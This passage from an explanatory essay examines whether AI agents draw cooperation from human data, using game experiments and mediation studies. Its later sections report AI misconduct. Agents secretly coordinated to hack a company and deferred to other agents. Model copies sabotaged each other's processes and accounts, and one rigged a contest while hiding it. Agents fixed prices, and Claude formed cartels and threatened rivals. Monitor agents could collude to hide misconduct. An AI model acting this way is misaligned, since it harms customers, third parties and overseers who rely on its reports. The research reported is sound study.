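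In Yokai, partners sort face-down cards, and each can learn what the other knows from the cards the other moves. The earlier comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 between runs, used nine cards and perfect memory. In that version, Other-Play scored 4.8 and Off-Belief Learning scored 2.8. With imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9 and GPT-6 Astra 6.5 between runs, while Other-Play scored zero. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 with imperfect memory, though over only 25 games. With 16 cards and perfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 8.0 between runs, while standard self-play scored zero even when paired with copies of itself.

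Programs written by models from different companies also worked together. In the Overcooked V2 and Yokai games tested, they did better than separate runs of the best earlier method that Chirra and colleagues compared them with. The programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair, although some pairs scored lower than a program paired with a copy of itself.

### Reading the conventions

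The same study provides a more direct test of human knowledge in Hanabi. The Will-Hanabi bot, a program written by hobbyists, follows the simplest level of the H-group conventions. Each coding agent wrote programs with and without a written description of these conventions. The table gives average scores out of 25, including those with the AH2AC2 bots, which Dizdarević and colleagues trained on recorded games to stand in for human players.

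| Agent | Own copy | Another run | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, conventions supplied | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
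| Hybrid of GPT-6 Astra's program and self-play | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Reading a description of the conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The agents also learned specific moves from the description, such as the "finesse". In this move, a player hints at a card that cannot be played yet, and the next player infers that they hold the card that must come first and plays it unseen. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs gave this hint at 0.35% of opportunities without the description and at 43% with it.

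The description made no clear difference with the AH2AC2 bots, which copy experienced players. Those players mix and adapt the conventions, so a program that follows the basic rules closely may still misread the bots.

The coding agents followed human conventions well but were weaker at Hanabi than the agents trained by self-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long series of moves implies. A neural network can learn this from billions of moves, so they combined the two. Their hybrid network minimises

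self-play loss − λ · average of log π(a_code | τ)

Here τ is again the player's history, a_code is the move the coding agent's program would make at that point, and π(a_code | τ) is the network's probability of making that move. The self-play loss falls as the network's score rises. The second term grows as π(a_code | τ) falls. With λ = 0.2, as in the study, it adds about 0.02 to the loss when that probability is 0.9, and about 0.46 when it is 0.1.

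The program therefore has much the same role as an anchor policy cloned from people. An anchor for Hanabi would normally need a large collection of recorded games, but this one came from a written description. The hybrid scored almost as high with copies of itself as ordinary self-play did, and it scored higher than any other agent with both kinds of bot. It also scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with itself. All of these partners were programs, so the study does not show how well the hybrid would play with people.

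### What explains the success?

The models may have memorised solutions to these games from their training data. Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking the models about the games and having a language model mark the answers. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or describe how to coordinate in them, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all six. The two Claude models tested named all six but could not draw any of them exactly.

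The researchers also designed two new kitchens, for which no stored solution could exist. In the first, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 when paired with their own copies and 66 when paired with programs from other runs. In the second, they scored 81 and 77. For standard self-play, the same change of partner lowered the score from 90 to 31 in the first kitchen and from 80 to 36 in the second. Memorised layouts are unlikely to explain most of the programs' success, although the new kitchens followed familiar rules and a model may know more than it can state when asked.

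General capability clearly matters. Weaker models scored lower both with their own copies and between runs. Those from the same company as GPT-6 Astra have presumably read much of the same text as it has, so a common background is not enough by itself. Revising a program after testing it improved the average score between runs in all 30 comparisons with the first version. In nine of ten games, even the programs GPT-6 Astra wrote without revision did better between runs than the strongest earlier method trained by reinforcement learning.

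Similarity between models doesn't seem to be enough either. Chirra and colleagues asked the same models to write programs that would score as high as possible with copies of themselves instead of with strangers. The most capable models wrote programs that scored very well in self-play but lost more points when paired with programs from other runs. The models' training was the same in both cases. The agents written to play with strangers were compatible because the models were trying to make them so and were capable enough to succeed.

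The best evidence that shared human knowledge helps separately built agents coordinate comes from Hanabi. Without the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while the methods that start without human data scored at most 5.56. Skill at Hanabi cannot explain this gap, because those methods scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 when each played with copies of itself. The models also remembered much of what the conventions say. They earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about the conventions, but only 42% to 75% when they had to apply the conventions to examples.

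Some of this compatibility might come from reasoning instead of memory, because people may have adopted conventions that suit the rules of the game. Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data, scored 19.70 with the AH2AC2 bots, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.1. But it scored only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, so this kind of reasoning can still work poorly with a partner that follows a particular written convention.

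Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge from pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) may help separately written programs coordinate, and that their study does not isolate this effect. The models came from different companies, but those companies train on overlapping collections of human text. The success of agents from different companies therefore shows that agents need not be copies of each other to coordinate, but it does not show that they could coordinate without shared knowledge.

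An experiment could isolate the effect of shared knowledge by changing the training text. Researchers would make two versions of the same text and reverse arbitrary associations in one, such as which of two options comes first or whether a lit lamp means "yes". They would train several models the same way on each version and check that all the models write equally good programs for tasks without a partner. Then they would compare pairs of models trained on the same version with pairs trained on different versions. If both kinds of pair did equally well in games that need a convention, general capability would be the better explanation for their coordination. If the mixed pairs did worse, the difference would measure how much the shared associations had helped.

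This would be expensive, because only the most capable models have coordinated well in the harder games. A cheaper version would use existing models and replace the names of the objects and signals with nonsense words, either the same words for both agents or different ones, while keeping the payoffs unchanged. Hayler and colleagues tried something similar when they renamed the two lamp signals "red" and "blue". The GPT models then removed the wall more often, while the two small models that had done well removed it less often. Wording therefore affects how models coordinate, but we can't tell from this test which associations came from human text.

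### Conventions that form during play

A common background matters most when agents meet for the first time, because agents that interact repeatedly can create their own conventions. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, which showed that groups of language models do this. The agents played the naming game, in which two randomly chosen members of a group each pick a word. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, yet the groups reliably settled on one word.

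Language model agents can coordinate quickly. In a standard mathematical model of the game, agents need a median of 2,076 encounters to agree. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every language model that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster.

*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes how groups in the 2025 study sometimes agreed on words that their members were unlikely to pick alone, which the researchers called collective bias. This could happen if, for example, agents gave up one word more readily than another after a mismatch. Each encounter would then slightly favour the word that agents were more likely to keep, even if few had started with it.

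In large populations, such a bias can decide the result in advance. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses work by Flint and colleagues, who gave simulated agents the choice probabilities of four language models. Above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement under the same conditions settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two to about ten thousand agents, depending on the model and the pair of words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* therefore argues that the result is not a true norm, because repeated runs would never produce a different result.

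However, this predictability would help agents that have never interacted. If two large populations of the same model always settle on the same word, members of one can understand members of the other. Populations of different models might settle on different words, because each model has its own bias.

Agents may converge even without a reward for matching. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent saw which of two meaningless options all the others had chosen, then chose again. Most models tended to follow the majority. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still did so in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. These are old models, and De Marzo told Öz that the results don't show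 that agents can work together on complex tasks.

AI agents might follow a majority because human text contains many examples of people doing so, but a model that has learned to continue patterns might also repeat the most common choice in front of it, whatever text it learned from. Agreement also doesn't have to last. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes a run in which all 24 agents had settled on a word when six of them began to insist on another. After 162 encounters, the whole group had switched to the new word.

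## Cooperation among AI agents that does not come from people

The agents in the naming game arrived at a convention of their own, which raises a doubt about premise 5. Even if human solutions carry over to AI partners, AI agents may have better ones. They can sometimes inspect a partner's internal workings, play against an exact copy of themselves, and receive exactly the reward the group receives. People can't do the first two, and in most jobs they can't do the third.

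### Programs that read each other

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting because their move cannot affect the other player's. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed this by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

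If both players submit this program, the texts match, and each player earns 1 with the payoffs given earlier. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a difference and defects, so A earns 0 or −0.5. Neither player gains by being the only one to change programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, and it needs no repeated rounds, reputation or data about people.

But exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a trivial edit, such as an added comment, makes the program defect against a functionally identical one. Two developers who had never been in touch would be unlikely to write identical text, so they would first have to agree on it, just as strangers in the corridor need to agree on a side.

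A more robust program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares this to tit-for-tat. Without the small chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after 19 steps on average. It always ends in cooperation, which each program in the chain then copies. A program that always defects earns only 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 points on average against this one. Larger groups are harder, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. With the same ε, if every program simulates two others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number grows exponentially.

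Another approach uses proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents programs that can cooperate even when their text differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one such program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

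Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if their searches are long enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be the claim that both cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true. The logical system that the programs use can prove this link from "P is provable" to P. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove such a link can also prove P itself, so a long enough search finds the proof.

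These results remove the temptation to defect, but agents must still choose among equilibria. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 0. Suppose A's program always cooperates and B's cooperates half the time, and each defects if the other's text is not the text it checks for. A earns 0.25 on average and B earns 1.25. A can't do better by switching programs, because B's program would then defect. An unfair deal can therefore be as stable as a fair one. Premise 1 applies again, and human ideas about fair division might help agents to choose.

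Agents may not need to know everything about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which the programs that earned more became more common. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended up cooperating. The researchers then gave each program only an estimate of which opponent it faced. In one version, a program cooperated if it was at least 80% sure its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the estimate removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, all the equilibria were mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed to be only 50% sure cooperated once the estimate removed 14% of the uncertainty.

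Language models are very different from these programs. Nobody can yet prove how a model with billions of parameters will behave, and companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters private. However, language models can write short programs to act for them. Being able to read a partner's code makes cooperation possible, but the models still have to write programs that aim to cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), some of the strategies that models wrote were cooperative, but others maximised their own payoff or were deceptive.

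### Playing against oneself

An agent that faces a copy of itself has another reason to cooperate, because the copy will probably choose as it does. Let r be the probability that both make the same choice. With the usual payoffs, an agent that cooperates can expect

r · 1 + (1 − r) · (−0.5) = 1.5r − 0.5

and one that defects can expect

r · 0 + (1 − r) · 1.5 = 1.5 − 1.5r

Cooperating earns more on average when r is above two thirds. Some people do not accept this argument, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and defecting earns half a point more whatever the copy does.

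Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models cooperate more when they are told they are playing themselves. Two models played a 20-round public-goods game in which each had 10 points per round to keep or contribute. The researchers told the models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. The second claim was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

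The table shows how much the average contribution changed when models were told they were playing themselves. The first number comes from the original experiment, and the second from a repeat with reworded instructions that no longer asked for reasoning or reminded the models every round who their opponent was.

| Model | Both told to favour the common good | Both given only the rules | Both told to maximise their own points |
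|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 / −0.5 | +0.5 / +0.3 | +3.0 / +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +0.5 / +0.2 | +3.3 / +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 / +0.4 | +0.2 / −0.2 | +2.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 / −0.1 | +0.1 / −0.4 | +2.6 / −0.6 |

In the original experiment, the belief made selfish models more generous and public-spirited models less so. Long and Teplica are not sure why, but they suspect that the models were thinking about their opponent's abilities and that the public-spirited ones may have become wary of defection. In the repeat, most of the effect disappeared and some of it reversed.

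In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together with the same instructions. When told to favour the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if it was also told that the other players were copies of itself. With the same information, Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more under those instructions, but less when instructed to be selfish. GPT-4o showed no significant change. These models are now old, and the game is simple. Still, telling models that they were playing with copies of themselves clearly affected their behaviour, though it did not reliably make them cooperate.

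### Trained together

Developers can also train agents as a group. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would do this, because several agents working in parallel can solve harder problems in less time, and hand-written instructions for dividing up the work are too rigid.

Whether such training teaches agents to cooperate depends on the reward. Suppose four agents each have a 30% chance of completing their own task, and one of them can give up its chance to run a test that raises the others' chances to 50%. This sacrifice raises the expected number of completed tasks from 1.2 to 1.5. If each agent is rewarded only for its own task, training discourages the sacrifice, because the agent that makes it loses its 30% chance of a reward. If every agent is rewarded for the group's total, training encourages it.

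Individual rewards can destroy cooperation that a model already had. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tended to cooperate at first, but standard reinforcement learning with other agents made them opportunistic. The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, a method that takes into account that the other players are learning too, to train models towards cooperation that others could not easily exploit. The loss of cooperation is further evidence for premise 4, that human solutions can disappear in training. The result with Advantage Alignment suggests that developers can restore cooperation without new human data.

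In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently secretly coordinated and hacked another company. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the research organisation METR documented cases in which agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group.

One proposed explanation is that OpenAI had trained agents on a shared reward, as in the example with four tasks, and that the agents kept cooperating in a setting where they no longer shared one. This is conjecture. Anderson notes in the essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that public information shows only subagent training, in which agents learn to do work that a coordinating agent assigns them.

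Another possible explanation is that subagent training taught agents to follow instructions they find in their environment, even from another agent with no authority over them. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to others. OpenAI knows how it trained the agents, so its belief carries some weight, but the belief does not come from a controlled comparison. The claim that deference alone led agents to give up their own scores has less support and is still conjecture.

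The two explanations make different predictions. If agents learned from a shared reward, they should make sacrifices when they expect the group to gain, whether or not anyone asks. If they learned to follow instructions, their choices should depend more on who asks and how firmly. The essay *Liquid intelligence* quotes a case from METR's report that fits both. An agent put off a promised sacrifice until another agent urged it to keep its word, and its reasoning then mentioned the benefit to the others as well as the promise. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could test whether agents make sacrifices that help the group when nobody asks, and whether they agree to requested sacrifices that have no benefit.

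*Liquid intelligence* also considers whether the agents were altruistic, but objects that they showed no such concern for the people running the company. It cites Long and Teplica's experiments to reject the possibility that the agents cooperated because they were copies of one another, but those results are too mixed to be strong evidence either way. The essay instead suggests that AI agents have only a weak boundary between themselves and others, so they treat text from another agent as part of their own work. It calls this hypothesis unproven.

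None of these explanations requires agents to have learned cooperation from people. But the models had first learned from human text, and they discussed promises and fairness in human terms. The case is evidence that later training can strengthen cooperation among AI agents, but it isn't evidence that the same training would have worked on models that hadn't learned from human text.

### Failures that people would recognise

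AI agents may also do badly when they behave like people. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Anthropic let them work for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

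With every model, the agents soon treated each other's interference as deliberate. They shut down each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their code. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or not at all.

Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so looking only at how a run ended can miss earlier conflict. In the more successful runs, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave way, even though this meant abandoning what their users had asked for. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language,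 and reminded itself not to get caught doing so.

Much of this, including the apologies and the rigged contest, is familiar from human disputes. The models seem to have learned how people escalate conflicts and how they end them. The result for Opus 4.6 also fits Affonso's finding that this model seldom forgives a defection. It will struggle to stop a feud, although a feud over a shared server is very different from a matrix game.

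In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of AI agents tended to rely on what everyone already knew, a well-known weakness of human committees. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

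### Failures from being alike

Other failures occur because the agents are so similar. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once on a joint programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and had no other way to coordinate. They all decided to request a slot many times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

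Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. This is a problem for the argument that copies have good reason to cooperate. The agents acted alike, as that argument assumes, but the similarity hurt them because each apparently chose to defect without considering that the others would too.

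Human habits can add to coordination problems, because many of them work only in a varied population. Suppose 100 drivers can take either of two roads, and each hears that the left one is clear. Some people will switch to it and others won't bother, so the traffic spreads out, but 100 copies of one agent may all switch and block the road. This could happen even if the agent copied the typical driver perfectly, because the differences between drivers kept the traffic moving. To preserve those differences, a developer would have to train agents to reproduce the range of human behaviour rather than its most common form.

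Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. But Ballestero and colleagues found that different models often gave the same answer when they had no reason to match, so mixing models from several companies should reduce uniformity but not eliminate it.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Price-fixing is cooperation among sellers. In the textbook pricing game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price barely covers their costs. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, and 30 customters want one item each. If all three charge 16, each earns 60. A seller that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost 180, but if the others then cut their prices permanently, it earns nothing afterwards. With n sellers, keeping the price high is at least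 as profitable as undercutting if the chance of another round is 1 − 1/n or more, which is 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight.

Anthropic ran games of this kind with three to eight agents and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", leaving customers out of "everyone". When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

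The AI sellers' similarity probably helped them collude, because agents that reason alike can reach the same price without discussing it. But human sellers also form cartels, so failures caused by similarity overlap with failures that people share. Anthropic could tell the two apart by running the game with agents built on different models. If those agents colluded just as quickly when they could not talk, similarity would matter less than the incentive to collude.

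Collusion also depends on how developers train a model. Anderson describes a business simulation in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training Claude in business tasks and in resisting agents that tried to exploit it. When the company left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

The outsiders can also be the people who supervise the agents. Some safety methods rely on one AI agent to report another's misconduct. If each agent gains by reporting but both do better when neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if they cooperate, the supervisor doesn't learn about the misconduct. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat cooperation in their simulations as a model of collusion, and suggest that designers limit how much such agents can find out about each other. This information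 would help two trading agents trust each other, but it could also help two monitors cover for each other. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that teams of agents can still carry out unethical or illegal tasks together even when each agent is individually aligned.

Cooperation among AI agents is therefore good only if it does not harm others. Records of human behaviour are a poor guide to that limit, because many norms, like those of the Turkana, protect only members of the group. Human writing is a better source, because it includes competition law, accounts of how cartels were exposed, and arguments about who deserves a say in an agreement, such as the contractualist arguments Levine and colleagues draw on.

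An agent can know the limit without keeping to it. Anthropic concludes that language models have inherited the content of human norms but not necessarily the disposition to act on them. The pricing experiment fits that view, though the agents were also following their instructions. A fairer test would give agents two equally profitable ways to cooperate, such as sharing a warehouse, which harms nobody, and fixing prices. An agent that has learned to keep to the limit would agree to share the warehouse but refuse to fix prices. Running the test on a base model and each of its later versions would show whether the model learned this from human text or from post-training.

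## Whether such AI helps people cooperate with each other

Premise 6 is that AI systems that have learned human ways of cooperating improve how people treat each other. An AI could do this by joining a group, designing or mediating the group's rules, or acting as one member's delegate, and researchers have tried all three with people. In many of the experiments, however, the AI followed a simple programmed rule. A good result in those experiments is evidence that AI can help people cooperate, but not that learning from human data is why it helps.

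### Joining the group

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave 4,000 people a colouring problem. Each of the 20 players in a network chose one of three colours and could change it at any time. The group succeeded if it reached a point within five minutes where no player shared a colour with a neighbour, and faster groups earned more.

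Players saw only their neighbours' colours, so a group could get stuck. Suppose two neighbouring players are both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Whichever colour either of them picks, one clash remains, so neither has a reason to change colour. Somebody has to make a move that looks pointless or even harmful before the group can find a solution.

In most sessions, three bots took the place of three people. A bot chose whichever colour reduced its own clashes, but some bots picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Groups without bots took a median of 232 seconds to reach a solution, and 20 of 30 succeeded. When bots with 10% randomness held the best-connected positions, the median fell to 103 seconds and 17 of 20 groups succeeded. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position differed significantly from the groups without bots. With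 nine comparisons, one could easily look significant by chance, but a joint test of all the groups also found a difference (p = 0.024).

The bots also changed how people dealt with each other, making clashes that nobody could resolve locally rarer even between people who had no link to a bot. In another experiment with 340 people, the bots worked about as well when the players knew about them. But these bots had not learned from human data. The researchers took the idea for the bots' rule from theories about the benefits of noise, though it resembles something people do. Groups without bots succeeded more often when their best-connected members sometimes chose a wrong colour.

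Colouring a network is a coordination game, so nobody gains by exploiting a helpful bot. In a social dilemma, however, people can keep their own money while the bot contributes. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, calculated which kinds of agent would lead people to contribute too. In their public-goods game, five players can each contribute one unit to a pool, which is multiplied by r and split equally. A contributor gets r/5 back from their own unit, so in a single round they recover the full unit only if r is at least 5.

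Agents that always contribute leave this threshold where it is, because they contribute whatever the player does. Now suppose that a share ρ of the other four players are agents that copy the player. By contributing, the player also brings in the copies' 4ρ units, so contributing pays if

r(1 + 4ρ)/5 ≥ 1, which gives r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ)

With one copying agent among the four, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5. With two, it falls to about 1.7.

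*AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026), a news report on the version of this study in *npj Complexity*, refers to "human players", but the players were 1,024 simulated ones whose tendency to contribute evolved over 10,000 generations. The agents did not learn from human data, since the model gave them the player's own probability of contributing. The model also assumes that the agents copy the player perfectly and in the same round, and it leaves out what the agents' owners give up when the agents contribute.

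Experiments with real people have not found the same effect. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one bot play ten rounds of a public-goods game. The final sample included 236 people. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average, and the researchers described it to players as either a person or an AI. Contributions started at 40 to 50 of a possible 100 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. Neither the bot's strategy nor its label made a significant difference.

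This is consistent with the model. In the experiment, each token returned 0.375 tokens to the person who contributed it. If one person gave an extra token, the matching bot would give about a third of a token more over the following rounds, which would raise the return to only 0.5. Keeping the token was still more profitable unless the other people also gave more in response. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Because every group contained a bot, the experiment can't show whether adding one to an all-human group changes anything.

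*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested reciprocating bots in a network of 16 people. In each round, players either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give all their neighbours 10 cents each, or gave nothing to any of them. Without bots, cooperation fell from 65% to 36% over 30 rounds. It fell similarly when each person had one extra neighbour that was a bot playing tit-for-tat, or one that was a bot that always cooperated. With about 5.4 neighbours, cooperating cost a person 27 cents a round, while a tit-for-tat bot gave back only 10 cents in the next round. Each extra bot would also add 5 cents to the cost, so if the human neighbours did not respond, it would take about five bots per person to make cooperation pay. Neither experiment therefore had enough reciprocating agents to test the model's main prediction.

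### How people treat an AI partner

A reciprocating AI can influence people only if they respond to it much as they would to a person. Mutzner and colleagues describe a "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with AI than with other people. They cite several studies, including Karpus and colleagues (2021), that link this penalty to people exploiting AI agents, which seem less sensitive to social cues and sanctions.

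The penalty may depend on how many people are in the group. Makovi and colleagues (2025) found the penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines. Letting players punish each other raised cooperation, but the penalty disappeared only when they could also reward each other. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, where most group members were people, the AI label is unlikely to have changed average contributions by more than about four tokens. People gave nearly identical answers about which contributions were socially acceptable whether or not they thought an AI was in the group, but they reported slightly less pressure to match the group's expectations when they thought one was.

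Whether people cooperate with an AI also depends on how it behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language-model agents and could talk to them first. The agents were selfish, cooperative or fair. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate with them about as often as people cooperate with each other, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises, as the human participants did.

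The result gives some support to the idea that an AI should behave like a person rather than like a saint. But all three kinds of agent ran on language models, which learn from human text, so training on that text alone cannot explain why the fair agents did better. The experiment measured cooperation between people and AI, not between people. People might carry a norm from dealing with an AI into their dealings with each other, but that would need a separate test.

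### Changing who is connected to whom

The 2020 bots did help when they offered people in the network the chance to make or break links with each other, instead of relying on their own example. Shirado and Christakis compared three ways of choosing these offers, testing each with eight groups of 16 people.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
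| New or broken links at random | 67% | 68% |
| A new link to someone who had cooperated | 70% | 32% |
| The chance to cut a link to someone who had defected | 60% | 79% |

The third method worked even when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. As links to defectors disappeared, cooperators formed clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors. The bots followed rules the researchers had written rather than learning from human data.

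In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) used an AI, which they call a social planner, that learned which links to recommend. Their game used the same payoffs but lasted 15 rounds. They built simulated players whose chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours they had, how many of those had cooperated, and their own disposition. They fitted these simple models to data from human games, including how often people accepted recommendations. They then trained the planner on the simulated players for up to 50 million rounds.

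Finally, they tested it with groups of 16 people, who could accept or reject each recommendation. Across the four conditions in the table, groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Programmed rule that separates cooperators from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
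| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner treated defectors more gently than the earlier bots had. It almost always recommended linking two cooperators and removing links between two defectors. Early in the game, it linked many defectors to cooperators, though it cut more of these mixed links later. Defectors usually ended up with only a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

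This result differs from that of the 2020 experiment, where introducing people to cooperators made cooperation collapse, but the bots in that experiment only added links. A defector with more cooperating neighbours earns more by defecting, and a cooperator with more neighbours has to pay for more people. Shirado and Christakis found that people cooperate more when they have fewer neighbours and when a larger share of those neighbours cooperate. The trained planner gave defectors fewer neighbours and made a larger share of those neighbours cooperators.

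Incentives cannot explain the whole result, because defectors under the trained planner earned at least as much on average as cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity also played a part. The number of links alone does not explain the result either, because cooperation fell when a different planner produced a similar number of links without regard to who cooperated.

McKee and colleagues then reduced the planner's approach to a simple rule based on the players' last choices and the round number. It recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, this rule worked about as well as the trained planner. Human data therefore helped to find a good rule, but applying it did not require an AI that had learned from people. An inventive researcher might have found the rule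 without the simulated players.

### A redistribution rule that people voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether human data helps to find better rules. In the game it used, one rich player receives 10 coins a round and three others receive the same or less. Each player keeps some coins and contributes the rest to a pool that grows by 60%. A redistribution rule then determines each player's share of the pool.

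The choice of rule affects what people contribute. Suppose the three poorer players have 2 coins each and contribute everything. The table shows what the rich player and each poorer player end up with under three standard rules.

| Rule | Rich player contributes everything | Rich player keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.4 and 6.4 | 12.4 and 2.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 16 and 3.2 | 10 and 3.2 |
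| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 6.4 and 6.4 | 10 and 3.2 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the rich player does better by keeping the coins, which leaves less for everyone else. The libertarian rule removes this incentive but preserves the initial inequality.

Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in six steps:

1. They collected data from about 4,000 people in pilot versions of the game.
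2. They trained neural networks by behavioural cloning to predict a player's next contribution from what everyone had received and contributed so far.
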